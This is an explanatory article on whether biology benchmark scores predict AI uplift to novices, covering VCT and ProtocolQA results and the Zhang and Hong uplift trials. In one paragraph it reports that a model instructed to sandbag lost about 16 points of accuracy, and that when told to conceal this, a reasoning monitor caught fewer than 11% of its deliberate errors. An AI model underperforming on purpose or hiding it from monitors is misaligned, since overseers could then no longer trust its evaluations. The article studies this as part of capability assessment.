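# Do biology benchmark scores predict how much AI models help novices?

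## Biology benchmarks, novice uplift and what prediction would require

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now outscore specialists on several written tests of laboratory biology. The companies that build these models publish the scores and treat them partly as a warning, because a model that answers practical virology questions better than a virologist might help someone with no training do work that used to take years to learn. A student or a small company with honest aims would welcome the same help. Both the risk and the benefit depend on how much a person gains from using the model, which the written tests don't measure because they test the model alone.

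A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. Most biology benchmarks are static, meaning that a tester asks a model a fixed set of questions, usually once each and with no human user involved, and scores the replies against an answer key. The result is the model's standalone score. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, writes several such tests. Some require the model to pick every correct answer from a list, while others have it write its own answer, which is graded against a rubric.

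Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with model access and what similar people, the control arm, achieve with only the internet. In an interactive evaluation, a user and a model work together over many turns and the tester scores their joint result. An interactive evaluation with human participants and a control arm is an uplift trial. Researchers have run a few uplift trials, and the results disagree. Gains were large on in silico tasks (those done wholly on a computer) but much smaller and uncertain in the wet lab, where people handle liquids, cells and other biological material.

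Novices have little or no training or practice in the biology at issue, but each study sets its own cutoff. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) classified participants by their self-reported backgrounds. Ten of its 57 novices came from fields such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), half of the participants were studying or had studied a biological science, though few had spent much time in a laboratory. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines its threshold for known biological weapons in terms of people with "basic technical backgrounds", and gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. A "novice" can therefore be a philosophy graduate or a biology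 student, and the two probably would not benefit equally from a model.

### What the benchmarks contain

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is the closest thing to a shared benchmark. TakeoverBench chose it for *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks model scores, because the major AI companies share it through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its 322 questions cover practical virology, with an emphasis on troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio says the topics include virus isolation, genetic manipulation and tissue culture. The test excludes general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

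PhD-level virologists, including some doctoral candidates, wrote the questions and reviewed one another's, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safeguards.) Each question describes a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

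An invented question about a school exercise shows the format. A student lays onion skin on a microscope slide, adds a drop of stain, lowers a cover slip flat onto the drop, and sees several perfect circles with dark rims. Which of these statements are true?

- The circles are probably air bubbles.
- The circles are probably cell nuclei.
- Lowering the cover slip at an angle would make the circles less likely.
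- Raising the magnification would get rid of the circles.
- If the circles stay put while the student moves the slide, the fault lies in the microscope and not on the slide.

The statements about air bubbles, the angled cover slip and the moving slide are true. Someone who spots the bubbles and knows the remedy, but misses the statement about the moving slide, scores zero.

Blind guessing rarely succeeds under this scoring. Five statements allow 32 combinations of true and false, so a guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option multiple-choice question. With ten statements, it succeeds about once in a thousand tries. All-or-nothing credit also widens the gaps between test-takers who judge most statements correctly. If a question has six statements and a test-taker judges each one independently (an unrealistic assumption), getting 78% of statements right gives full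 credit on about 22% of questions (0.78^6). Getting about 90% right gives full credit on about 55%, more than twice as many.

The 36 virologists who supplied the expert baseline for VCT averaged 22.1%, and the best models now score in the fifties. The virologists were answering questions in their own field, and they could have averaged 22% while knowing most of what each question covers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the experts who set the baselines had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. The comparison with models rests on a small group of experts, who often answered only a subset of a test, as SecureBio notes.

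LAB-Bench is older and broader than VCT. Laurent and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published it in 2024. Its questions are single-select, meaning that only one option is correct. In this format, the onion question would become "What are the circles?" with a short list of possible answers. The best standalone LAB-Bench score that Zhang and colleagues report, using models from mid-2025, is 60.5%. This isn't comparable to a 60.5% score on VCT, because a model can get a good part of its LAB-Bench score by guessing or by eliminating implausible options.

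ProtocolQA, one part of LAB-Bench, tests knowledge of laboratory procedures. Each question contains a common published protocol with a serious error added and a description of the failed result that would follow, and the test-taker must choose how to fix the procedure. A question based on the onion case would include the instructions with the flat cover slip, mention the dark-rimmed circles, and offer several possible changes. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions as short-answer questions to make the test harder and more realistic. Then 19 PhD scientists, each with more than a year of wet-lab experience, answered them for OpenAI, which uses the group's 80th-percentile score, 54%, as its baseline.

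Even in the short-answer version, test-takers learn from the question that something went wrong, that the fault is in the written procedure, and that the circles are the symptom that matters. A student alone with a microscope might mistake the circles for cells and draw them as cells.

### Where the scores stand

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists in the VCT baseline, or about 34 of 36, on questions within their own specialities. The result became widely known and did much to prompt the question of what novices could do with such a model. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and found that it beat every expert who had taken VCT, making it the second model to do so after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once a model has outscored everyone in the comparison group, its percentile can't rise any further, so only raw scores can show further improvement.

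| Model | VCT score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' average | 22.1% | OpenAI |
| o3 (April 2025) | 44% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 48% | TakeoverBench |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 55% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 58% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 59% | Anthropic |

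Later releases don't seem to have changed this picture much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on a model OpenAI released in November 2026, found mixed changes across benchmarks and no distinct step up in biological capability.

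Differences of a few points in the table mean little. Anthropic updated the software it uses to run VCT and published scores from the old and new versions for two leading models. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the old version, but the update was enough to put Mythos 5 ahead, by 59% to 55%. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which seems right.

Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. Developers train models to decline some dangerous requests, and a model may decline a benchmark question for the same reason. GPT-6 Astra's 55.8% gives no credit for refusals. OpenAI counts every refusal as correct to get a cautious upper bound, which raises the score to 63.1%. SecureBio excludes refused questions, and got 57.8% from a pre-release version of the same model. All three are defensible measures of what Astra can do on VCT.

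On the short-answer version of ProtocolQA, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, both below the 54% reference line. It does worse than a good bench scientist at finding a planted error in a published procedure, even though it scores more than twice as high as the average virologist on VCT. Part of the difference must come from format, since VCT gives Astra a list of statements to judge, while short-answer ProtocolQA requires it to write its own answer. Part may come from the baselines, since the 36 virologists in VCT's comparison group and the 19 assorted PhD scientists in ProtocolQA's may not be equally strong.

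OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how a developer gets from such scores to a judgment about novices. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The company hypothesises that a main bottleneck for novices is learning wet-lab skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so it tests models on these with four written tests, including VCT and ProtocolQA. Astra exceeded the reference line on three of the four, and OpenAI therefore treats it as High as a precaution. On one of those three, a set of 60 questions about tacit knowledge, Astra's raw score of 63% was below the 80% line, and it crossed only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes. OpenAI adds that wet-lab trials with people may change the conclusion. The classification is reasonable as a precaution, but as a forecast of what novices would achieve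 it depends entirely on the hypothesis about the bottleneck.

### How to put a number on uplift

Suppose researchers give 100 novices a harmless laboratory exercise with only the internet, and 20 finish it. Another 100 novices get the internet and a language model, and 30 finish. There are three common ways to express the gain.

The plainest is the difference in percentage points: 30% minus 20% is 10 points. Out of every hundred people who try, ten more succeed.

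The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. With rates of 30% and 20%, the ratio is 1.5, meaning a person with the model is one and a half times as likely to finish. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is more often an illness than a success.

The odds ratio does the same with odds in place of rates. Odds compare successes with failures, so the model group has odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, and the control group has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing 0.43 by 0.25 gives about 1.7. An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio for the same data, and the two are close only when success is rare. Statisticians like the odds ratio because it comes directly from the regression models they use to adjust for differences between participants and tasks, but it is easy to misread.

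Keeping the risk ratio fixed at 1.5 and changing how hard the exercise is shows how far the measures can drift apart:

| Success with internet only | Success with model | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 1 point | 1.5 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 | 1.71 |
| 60% | 90% | 30 points | 1.5 | 6.0 |

A headline of "50% more likely to succeed" would fit every row. Which column matters depends on the question. Someone worried about how many more people could complete a dangerous procedure needs the difference and a rough idea of how many would try. Someone asking whether the model helps at all may prefer the ratio, but ratios are unstable when few people succeed, because two or three more successes can double them.

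The published trials use more than one of these measures. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without. That figure is an odds ratio, though most readers will take it as a risk ratio. The adjusted success rates are roughly 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, so the risk ratio is about 3.4 and the difference is about 12 percentage points, which is still a large gain. Hong and colleagues report risk ratios for task success but an odds ratio for how far participants got through a procedure, so readers have to check which measure each number is before comparing the two studies.

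The control arm's success rate also limits uplift. If 60% of people can complete a task with the internet alone, a model can raise that rate by at most 40 percentage points, however well it scores on a benchmark.

### Three things "scores predict uplift" could mean

A test's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast the outcome people use them to forecast. A university can check an entrance exam by comparing admitted students' scores with their later grades. For biology benchmarks, the outcome is uplift. But "benchmark scores predict uplift" combines three separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

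Most people have in mind the boldest of these claims, that a high score means large uplift. They infer from "the model beats virologists" that "a novice with the model can do what virologists do". Because this claim is about the size of the uplift, it requires a way to convert test scores into gains in human success, which the benchmarks don't provide. The claim could be badly wrong even if every score were accurate.

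A weaker claim is that benchmark scores rank models correctly, so that a higher-scoring model gives more uplift than a lower-scoring one. This could be true even if the bold claim is false. For example, uplift in the laboratory might rise only from one percentage point to three as VCT scores rise from 30% to 60%, in which case the ranking would be correct but the uplift would still be tiny. It is also possible that several models all give large uplift but their scores don't show which gives more. Anyone who runs a single trial and then judges later models by their benchmark results is assuming that the ranking claim is true.

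To test whether benchmark scores predict how much models help novices, researchers would have to give different models to separate, comparable groups and see whether the groups with higher-scoring models did better. Comparing people with and without a model isn't enough. Both Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues let participants move freely among several models, which is closer to how people behave but yields only one overall figure for the effect of having access to models. Leading models also scored within a few points of each other on VCT through the second half of 2026, which left hardly any ranking to compare with novices' results.

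The negative claim, that a low score rules out uplift, is logically independent of the bold claim. The bold claim is that a high score is sufficient for large uplift, whereas the negative claim implies that a high score is necessary for uplift. A model might need to know the biology to help anyone, but still help very little when it does know it.

The negative claim has probably been used the most in practice. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial that Hong and colleagues describe, writes in a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that until recently companies could point to below-expert benchmark scores to help rule out risk. That use has mostly ended because models now beat experts on most of the benchmarks. ProtocolQA might have been an exception, since Astra scored below experts on it, but OpenAI did not treat that result as reassuring because the other tests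 suggested the opposite.

I think it was right not to, because an expert is the wrong standard for this purpose. This argument is in the spirit of the negative claim's critics.

A model that fixes 41% of faulty protocols may be less useful than a good bench scientist but still much more useful than a beginner's other options. A model can also score low because it refuses to answer or because of weak elicitation, meaning that the testers' prompts, tools and follow-up questions do not bring out what it can do. OpenAI therefore treats all its results as a lower bound. A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. These results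 are not evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to, but a low score is reassuring only if the model tried to do well.

### What has to hold for a high score to mean large uplift

Uplift is the difference in success rate between people with a model and people with only the internet. A model's benchmark score on its own measures neither group's success rate, so predicting uplift from it requires at least five assumptions.

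- **The questions sample what the task needs.** VCT covers troubleshooting in virology, and a real project also involves choosing materials, planning weeks of work and deciding when to start again. The premise fails if the step that defeats most novices is one that no question touches, a gap that newer benchmarks built from laboratory records try to narrow.
- **The model gives equally good answers to a novice's own wording.** A virologist wrote each VCT scenario and put in the details that matter. A novice may leave out the one detail on which the answer turns, or ask about the wrong problem altogether.
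- **The novice recognises good advice and acts on it.** A model with 58% on VCT makes at least one mistake on the other 42% of questions, and a person at a bench has no answer key. The novice may follow a confident error, or distrust a correct answer and drop it.
- **Text and images suffice for hands-on work.** Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by practice or demonstration and find hard to put into words. Someone can know perfectly well that a cover slip goes down at an angle and still trap air under it, because the hand has not learned the movement.
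- **The internet alone would not have served as well.** A standalone score stays the same whether or not a good video on the subject exists. If one does, the control arm may succeed just as often, and uplift will be close to zero however good the model's advice was.

The premise about hands-on work is harder to assess than it looks, because VCT's designers tried to include tacit knowledge. But they could include only the part that an expert can put into a written statement and mark as true or false. Hong and colleagues call the bodily kind "somatic" tacit knowledge and count it among the things that VCT and LAB-Bench do not capture.

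Departures from these assumptions can cause errors in either direction. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single-shot score, from one question and one reply, could understate what a person can do with a model as well as overstate it. A user can talk to several models for hours, compare their answers, report what happened and try again. A model that gets a question wrong at first may get it right once the user describes the result. Even a novice who asks poor questions can ask many of them, whereas a single-shot test gives the model one attempt.

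## Novices answering questions and writing plans with model help

Only trials with people can show whether a model's standalone score overstates or understates what a novice achieves with it. In the first such trials, in 2024 and 2025, participants wrote plans for a biological attack and graders scored the plans. A February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues used benchmark questions instead, so it can compare novices with models, novices without them, and the models alone on the same tests.

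### Plan-writing trials in 2024 and 2025

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial that RAND, an American policy research institute, ran with 36 experts, students and novices. One group planned with only the internet, and the others also had one of two language models. Compared with the internet-only group, scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Novices who had a model still wrote plans that were very unlikely to work.

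The trial had two weaknesses. Participants used the public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests, so RAND measured the models and their safeguards together. And with 36 people split into three groups, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

In a trial published in January 2024, OpenAI dealt with the refusals by giving participants a research-only version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. The participants were 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students with some training. On a ten-point scale, model access raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. The overall effect was not statistically significant, so the experts' larger gains are only weak evidence against the worry that models help novices most. The students were also not quite novices, and GPT-4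 is much weaker than the models of 2025.

By 2025 the benchmark scores had moved. Anthropic wrote that Claude had gone, within a year, from scoring below world-class experts on VCT to scoring comfortably above them. If high scores meant large uplift, novices with Claude should have started writing much better plans. In the trial that Anthropic described in March 2025 they improved only mildly, and even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Zhang and colleagues describe the gains in the company's trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models as notable, and the results helped persuade Anthropic to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. These trials were tiny, though. Zhang and colleagues complain of samples of 8 to 10 people, and in a group of that size one unusually able planner can move the average. (Anthropic's trials in 2026 used trained biologists.)

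A plan also has no answer key, so graders have to judge it, and the score they give can't be compared with a model's score on VCT.

### How Zhang and colleagues set up their study

Researchers from Scale AI (which supplies data and tests to AI developers), SecureBio and two universities divided the work between two groups of novices.

The ten participants from non-STEM backgrounds included one who was studying computer science and another who was taking a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without, so each person's ability affected the results in both conditions.

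The 47 participants with STEM backgrounds did the coding tasks and the long virology task. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one condition, and most did only one task.

| Task set | What it tests | Questions or tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting in virology | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Practical understanding of work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
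| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Basic laboratory techniques and calculations | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Literature, figures, sequences and protocols | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research questions with up to five parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) | Coding, including simulated laboratory equipment | 3 | 5 hours |
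| Long-Form Virology | One design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Participants in the model group used a tool with access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about a third of all messages. Participants could also send one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, and they did so in 37.5% of tasks. The control group could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI search summaries.

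Every 30 minutes, everyone submitted a best guess and a confidence rating from 1 to 100. They stopped when time ran out or when they decided they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

### What the overall gain amounts to

Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight task sets. Across the study, their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

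The "4.16×" in the abstract's "4.16× more accurate" is the odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. The control arm's adjusted accuracy was roughly 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 to 19, or an accuracy of 18%, which matches the reported "over 17%" allowing for rounding. An accuracy 4.16 times the control arm's would be 20.8%. The same conversion puts the ends of the confidence interval at about 12% and 27%, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than reported.

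The odds ratio overstates the relative increase in scores more on the task sets where novices with models did best. On HPCT, accuracy rose about fourfold, from 10.4% to 41.3%, but the odds ratio is 6.1. On one of the ABC-Bench coding tasks, the mean score rose 4.7-fold, from 16.7% to 77.8%, but the odds ratio would be 17.5.

The largest gap in the study, 77.8% against 16.7%, was on a coding task. Only fifteen participants took each of the three coding tasks, so these percentages may well represent seven successes among nine people in one group and one among six in the other. On another coding task, both groups scored zero.

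*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post that its author drafted with AI help, objects that 17% is still a poor score. It would be poor on a school exam, but three of the tests use all-or-nothing marking, under which even VCT's virologists averaged about 22%.

That scoring rule can also exaggerate a small improvement in understanding. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by counting how many choices a participant would have had to add or remove to reach the correct set. Novices with models were closer to the correct set on VCT, HPCT and MBCT at every checkpoint, so the scoring rule did not create the gain.

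On most of the task sets, including HPCT and World Class Biology, the scores of novices with models also rose with time, while the control arm's scores stayed nearly flat. A test that stopped after the first half hour would have understated the uplift.

*Novice Uplift?* found much larger gains than the 2024 trials did and attributes the difference to its generous time limits. The results don't fit that explanation well, since VCT and HPCT allowed only an hour and a half per question and showed big gains, whereas the 13-hour task showed none. Stronger models are a likelier cause. The change in what was measured probably mattered too, because one correct inference can earn credit on a question with an answer key, whereas a single mistake can make a plan fail despite many correct inferences.

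### Novices with models compared with models alone

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| MBCT | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| HLE | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

A dash means the text of Zhang and colleagues' paper gives no number. The 49.2% and 60.5% appear to be the best single model's scores.

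According to the paper, novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that have an expert baseline, including VCT and HPCT. But the experts had at most 30 minutes per question, while novices could spend 90. With the same time, experts might have closed the gap on VCT, which was only 5.5 points. On MBCT, the experts scored higher than the novices despite having less time.

The last column is the most relevant to prediction. On MBCT and LAB-Bench, novices would have scored far higher by copying the best model's answers. The same was probably true on VCT. TakeoverBench lists o3, which participants could use, at 44% on VCT, and Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) reports that it scored about twice as high as the experts on the text-only questions. Neither figure comes from the 60 questions that the novices saw, but both put o3 well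 above 27.7%. Part of the shortfall must come from how participants questioned the models and which answers they believed.

Comparing novices with the best model is a little unfair to the novices, because researchers identify the best model after marking all the answers, while a novice has to choose a model without knowing how it will score. The average model is a fairer comparison in that respect, and novices matched its score almost exactly on HPCT.

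HLE reversed the pattern. Novices with models scored 27.8%, which was 6.7 points above the best model and 17 above the average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin, though it could be right. The study used only 18 HLE questions, so 27.8% is equivalent to five correct answers and the best model's 21.1% to just under four. Some participants also found HLE questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting HLE answers early. The paper also lists the HLE format as single-choice in one place and short-answer in another. If people and models answered in different formats, their scores aren't comparable.

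Even with HLE excluded, the models' own scores in the table did not reliably predict the scores of novices using models. The models' scores nearly matched the novices' on HPCT, but were about 18 points higher on LAB-Bench and nearly twice as high on MBCT. On HLE, they were lower than the novices'. The best model scored more than twice as high on MBCT as on HLE, yet the novices it was helping scored slightly lower on MBCT than on HLE.

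This was about the easiest possible test of a standalone score as a predictor. The forecast concerned the same benchmarks and the same generation of models, and the novices only had to produce the kind of answers the models could produce by themselves. Forecasting laboratory work would require extrapolating much further from the score.

The control arm's scores are also known for VCT and HPCT, and novices with model help scored 22.6 and 30.9 points higher, respectively. Two benchmarks are too few to show whether higher model scores go with larger gains, and this comparison is between tests, not between models.

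### Why models made no difference on the longest task

Long-Form Virology was a 13-hour task, with two hours of learning followed by six parts. The control arm averaged 58.2% and the novices with models averaged 53.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to giving both groups, at the start, a copy of the published paper on which the whole task depends. Finding that paper would have been a large part of the work. Once participants had it, they had to understand and apply it, which the control group could also do. One control participant wrote afterwards that a model had seemed less necessary here than on other tasks, because the technical documentation was good and there was little information to find.

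If the explanation holds, the control group's resources removed the uplift. The same models would presumably have shown a larger gain if the researchers had withheld the paper.

Nobody tested that explanation, and there are other possible ones. Only 15 people took the task. The group with models did better on the fourth part and the control group did better on the second, third and fifth, a mixed result that noise in a small sample tends to produce. When the researchers ran four models on the task without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts, so participants may also have had less help available than on the other task sets.

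Comparing the participants with the models alone is no easier. The researchers counted refusals as zeros, which lowered the models' average. They also didn't give the models the key paper, though the models found suitable literature by themselves. The instructions for human participants left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria in the final part, so people and models answered slightly different questions.

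Scale AI says in its own summary of the study that the gaps were largest on the longer, more complex tasks. The five-hour coding task fits that description, but the longest and most complex task had no gap in the models' favour.

### More confident, and somewhat better calibrated

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance. Both groups of novices were badly overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, novices in the control arm scored about 35% on average, and novices with models scored about 45%.

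Confident answers were more likely to be right when they came from novices with models, but these novices also gave confident answers much more often. Their confidence ratings clustered between 90 and 100, while the control arm's were spread across the scale. The novices with models also rated the tasks as easier.

These two findings have opposite implications for the number of confident mistakes. Suppose that novices with models are certain of 60 out of 100 answers and novices without models are certain of 20. These counts are invented, but with the study's accuracies, the first group would make 33 confident mistakes and the second 13. A better-calibrated group can therefore make more errors that nobody stops to check. A written test penalizes a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one, but in a laboratory a confident mistake could lead a beginner to spend days on the wrong approach.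 A score on a question set doesn't measure that harm.

### What participants wrote about the models

After each task, participants wrote a paragraph or more about how it had gone. A language model labelled these notes without being told which group they came from. According to the labels, 93.5% of participants with models had used them to look things up, 80.5% had asked for a direct answer, and 83.1% had checked at least some of what the models gave them. When several models disagreed, 51.9% had been unsure which to believe. One participant wrote that Claude and Gemini had contradicted each other on a VCT question, so they had to research the point elsewhere.

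Participants most often named explanations of concepts (35%) or finding information (25%) as the most useful kind of help, and only 12% named error detection. But the notes recorded the correction of a major error 37 percentage points more often when participants had models. This suggests that error correction raised scores more than participants realised, although the confidence interval for the difference is wide (6 to 67 points).

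The most widely repeated of these figures is Zhang and colleagues' finding that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. They infer that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. But they did not ask about refusals directly, and the percentage counts notes that contain no complaint. *Novice Uplift?* adds that most of the questions were too harmless to provoke a refusal. It goes too far in treating only Long-Form Virology as sensitive, since HPCT is about human pathogens, but its main point is sound. VCT deliberately leaves out overtly hazardous material, so smooth progress through it is weak evidence of how a model responds to a dangerous request.

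The labels also call for caution. The percentages fit a base of 77, and no group of 57 or fewer people could produce the full set. The analysis probably counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each task set they worked on. The label for refusals by a language model appears in 22.1% of the control arm's cases, even though that arm had no models. Either the labelling was noisy or the label means something other than its name suggests.

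### How far the design supports the result

Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier trials for having 8 to 10 participants, but their own study had only ten people answering the written questions. Ten people answering 206 questions provide far more information than ten people writing one plan each, but that doesn't make them representative of novices in general. Usually two participants answered each question, and one person who was unusually good at searching or prompting would have affected the results for several task sets.

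The paper mentions that part of the sample had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts for them, which most novices lack. That experience would make the measured uplift larger than a typical novice could expect. A member of the control arm also explained an answer to a LAB-Bench question by referring to "past wet lab work", and experience of that kind would make the measured uplift smaller.

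*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls Zhang and colleagues' study and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial "Two New RCTs" (randomised controlled trials). The label fits only the STEM group in Zhang and colleagues' study. The other ten alternated between working with and without a model in a fixed order, and picked their next questions from whichever benchmark had the fewest completed tasks. Alternation is a reasonable design, but what someone learned with a model on one question could help them on the next question without one, which would shrink the gap between the conditions.

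Participants always knew which condition they were in, because there is no placebo for a language model. The researchers acknowledge that expectations could therefore have biased the results. Their questionnaire probably reinforced those expectations by asking participants, after each task without models, which of the day's biggest roadblocks a model might have helped them overcome. Someone who had answered that question a dozen times would have a good idea of what the study was expected to find, and might give up sooner the next time a search went badly. Participants could stop whenever they felt they were getting nowhere, so lower effort may partly explain why the control arm's scores stayed flat.

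Cheating is a smaller concern. The platform logged every use of its own models, though it couldn't detect use of other models. Most participants in the written tasks were on-site staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Any secret model use in the control arm would have made the uplift look smaller than it was.

Participants could find some questions online, but only those from HLE and LAB-Bench, the two task sets with public answers. For LAB-Bench, the researchers asked participants not to look up the answers and trusted them to comply. The large gains on VCT and HPCT don't depend on either benchmark.

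Claude Opus 4 came out about halfway through the study, and the researchers added it to the tool. Only 11% of participants used it, and the analysis found no significant effect on the results. The models' age matters more, because they date from mid-2025 and newer ones score higher on VCT. Novices might do better with newer models, but the results on MBCT and HLE give little reason to assume that the novices' scores would rise proportionally.

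None of these faults seems able to produce a gain from 5% to over 17% by itself, and some would have made the gain smaller. Models clearly helped these novices answer hard biology questions. It is less certain exactly how much they helped, or how much they would help someone with no practice using models.

### What it means that the outcome was a test score

Scale AI's summary opens by suggesting that, in some cases, a person with a model can approximate years of study in hours. The study can't quite show that, because its outcome was a set of benchmark scores. A virologist with years of training can do a great deal that VCT doesn't test, so a novice who matches the virologist's score has matched only one product of that training.

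The design also gave novices help they would not have in practice. Every participant started from an expert-written question that already contained the relevant details, and could paste it straight into a model. So the study hardly tested whether models answer well when novices have to describe the problem in their own words. It did test whether novices could recognise good advice, which they often failed to do on MBCT and LAB-Bench. It provides no evidence on whether text is enough to teach hands-on work.

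*From Protocol to Pipette* describes the tasks as tests of knowledge retrieval, reasoning and protocol design, and contrasts them with the physical skill that Hong and colleagues measured. The contrast depends on the same person doing both kinds of work. If a novice did the thinking with a model and trained staff or an automated laboratory did the physical work, gains on written questions might carry over more directly. The commentary calls this the next important arrangement to test.

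## Novices doing laboratory work with model help

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study worked only on computers. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a different group of novices work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the 153 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, then counted how many completed a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people with only the internet finished the core tasks, as did four of the 77 who also had models.

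### How the trial worked

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attended 37 on average. People with more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques could not enrol. Most participants were undergraduates, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of laboratory experience. However, they were probably quicker learners than most people. The 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test at the end averaged about 115 in both arms, compared with 100 for the general population.

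Participants in the model arm could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hong and colleagues chose these companies' models because they scored highest on biology benchmarks, including VCT and ProtocolQA, so the trial is a fairly direct test of the claim that high scores mean large uplift. The models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, with GPT-5 added about two weeks before the end. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, so blocked requests are less likely to explain a small effect than in RAND's 2024 trial.

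Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using language models. The control arm then worked on devices that blocked language models and AI search summaries. In an exit survey, four of the 76 participants in that arm admitted to using an AI tool at least once, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

There were five tasks:

- **Micropipetting**, a warm-up, meant measuring out tiny volumes of liquid accurately.
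- **Cell culture** meant keeping human cells alive and multiplying through several transfers.
- **Molecular cloning** meant joining supplied pieces of DNA into a specified whole.
- **Virus production** meant getting cells to make a harmless virus.
- **RNA quantification** meant measuring how much RNA a sample contained.

The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production. Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure, and nobody showed them how to use the equipment. They had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as many times as they liked and work on several at once. However, they had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production.

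Finishing all three core tasks was much easier than making a virus from scratch. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the cloning, and kept the tasks separate for safety, so participants didn't have to use the product of one task in the next. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that any participant could have set up a laboratory or run a whole project alone.

Participants submitted samples under code names, and the assessors received the samples in batches that mixed the two arms. This kept the assessors from favouring either arm, even unconsciously. The participants knew which arm they were in, as did those in Zhang and colleagues' study.

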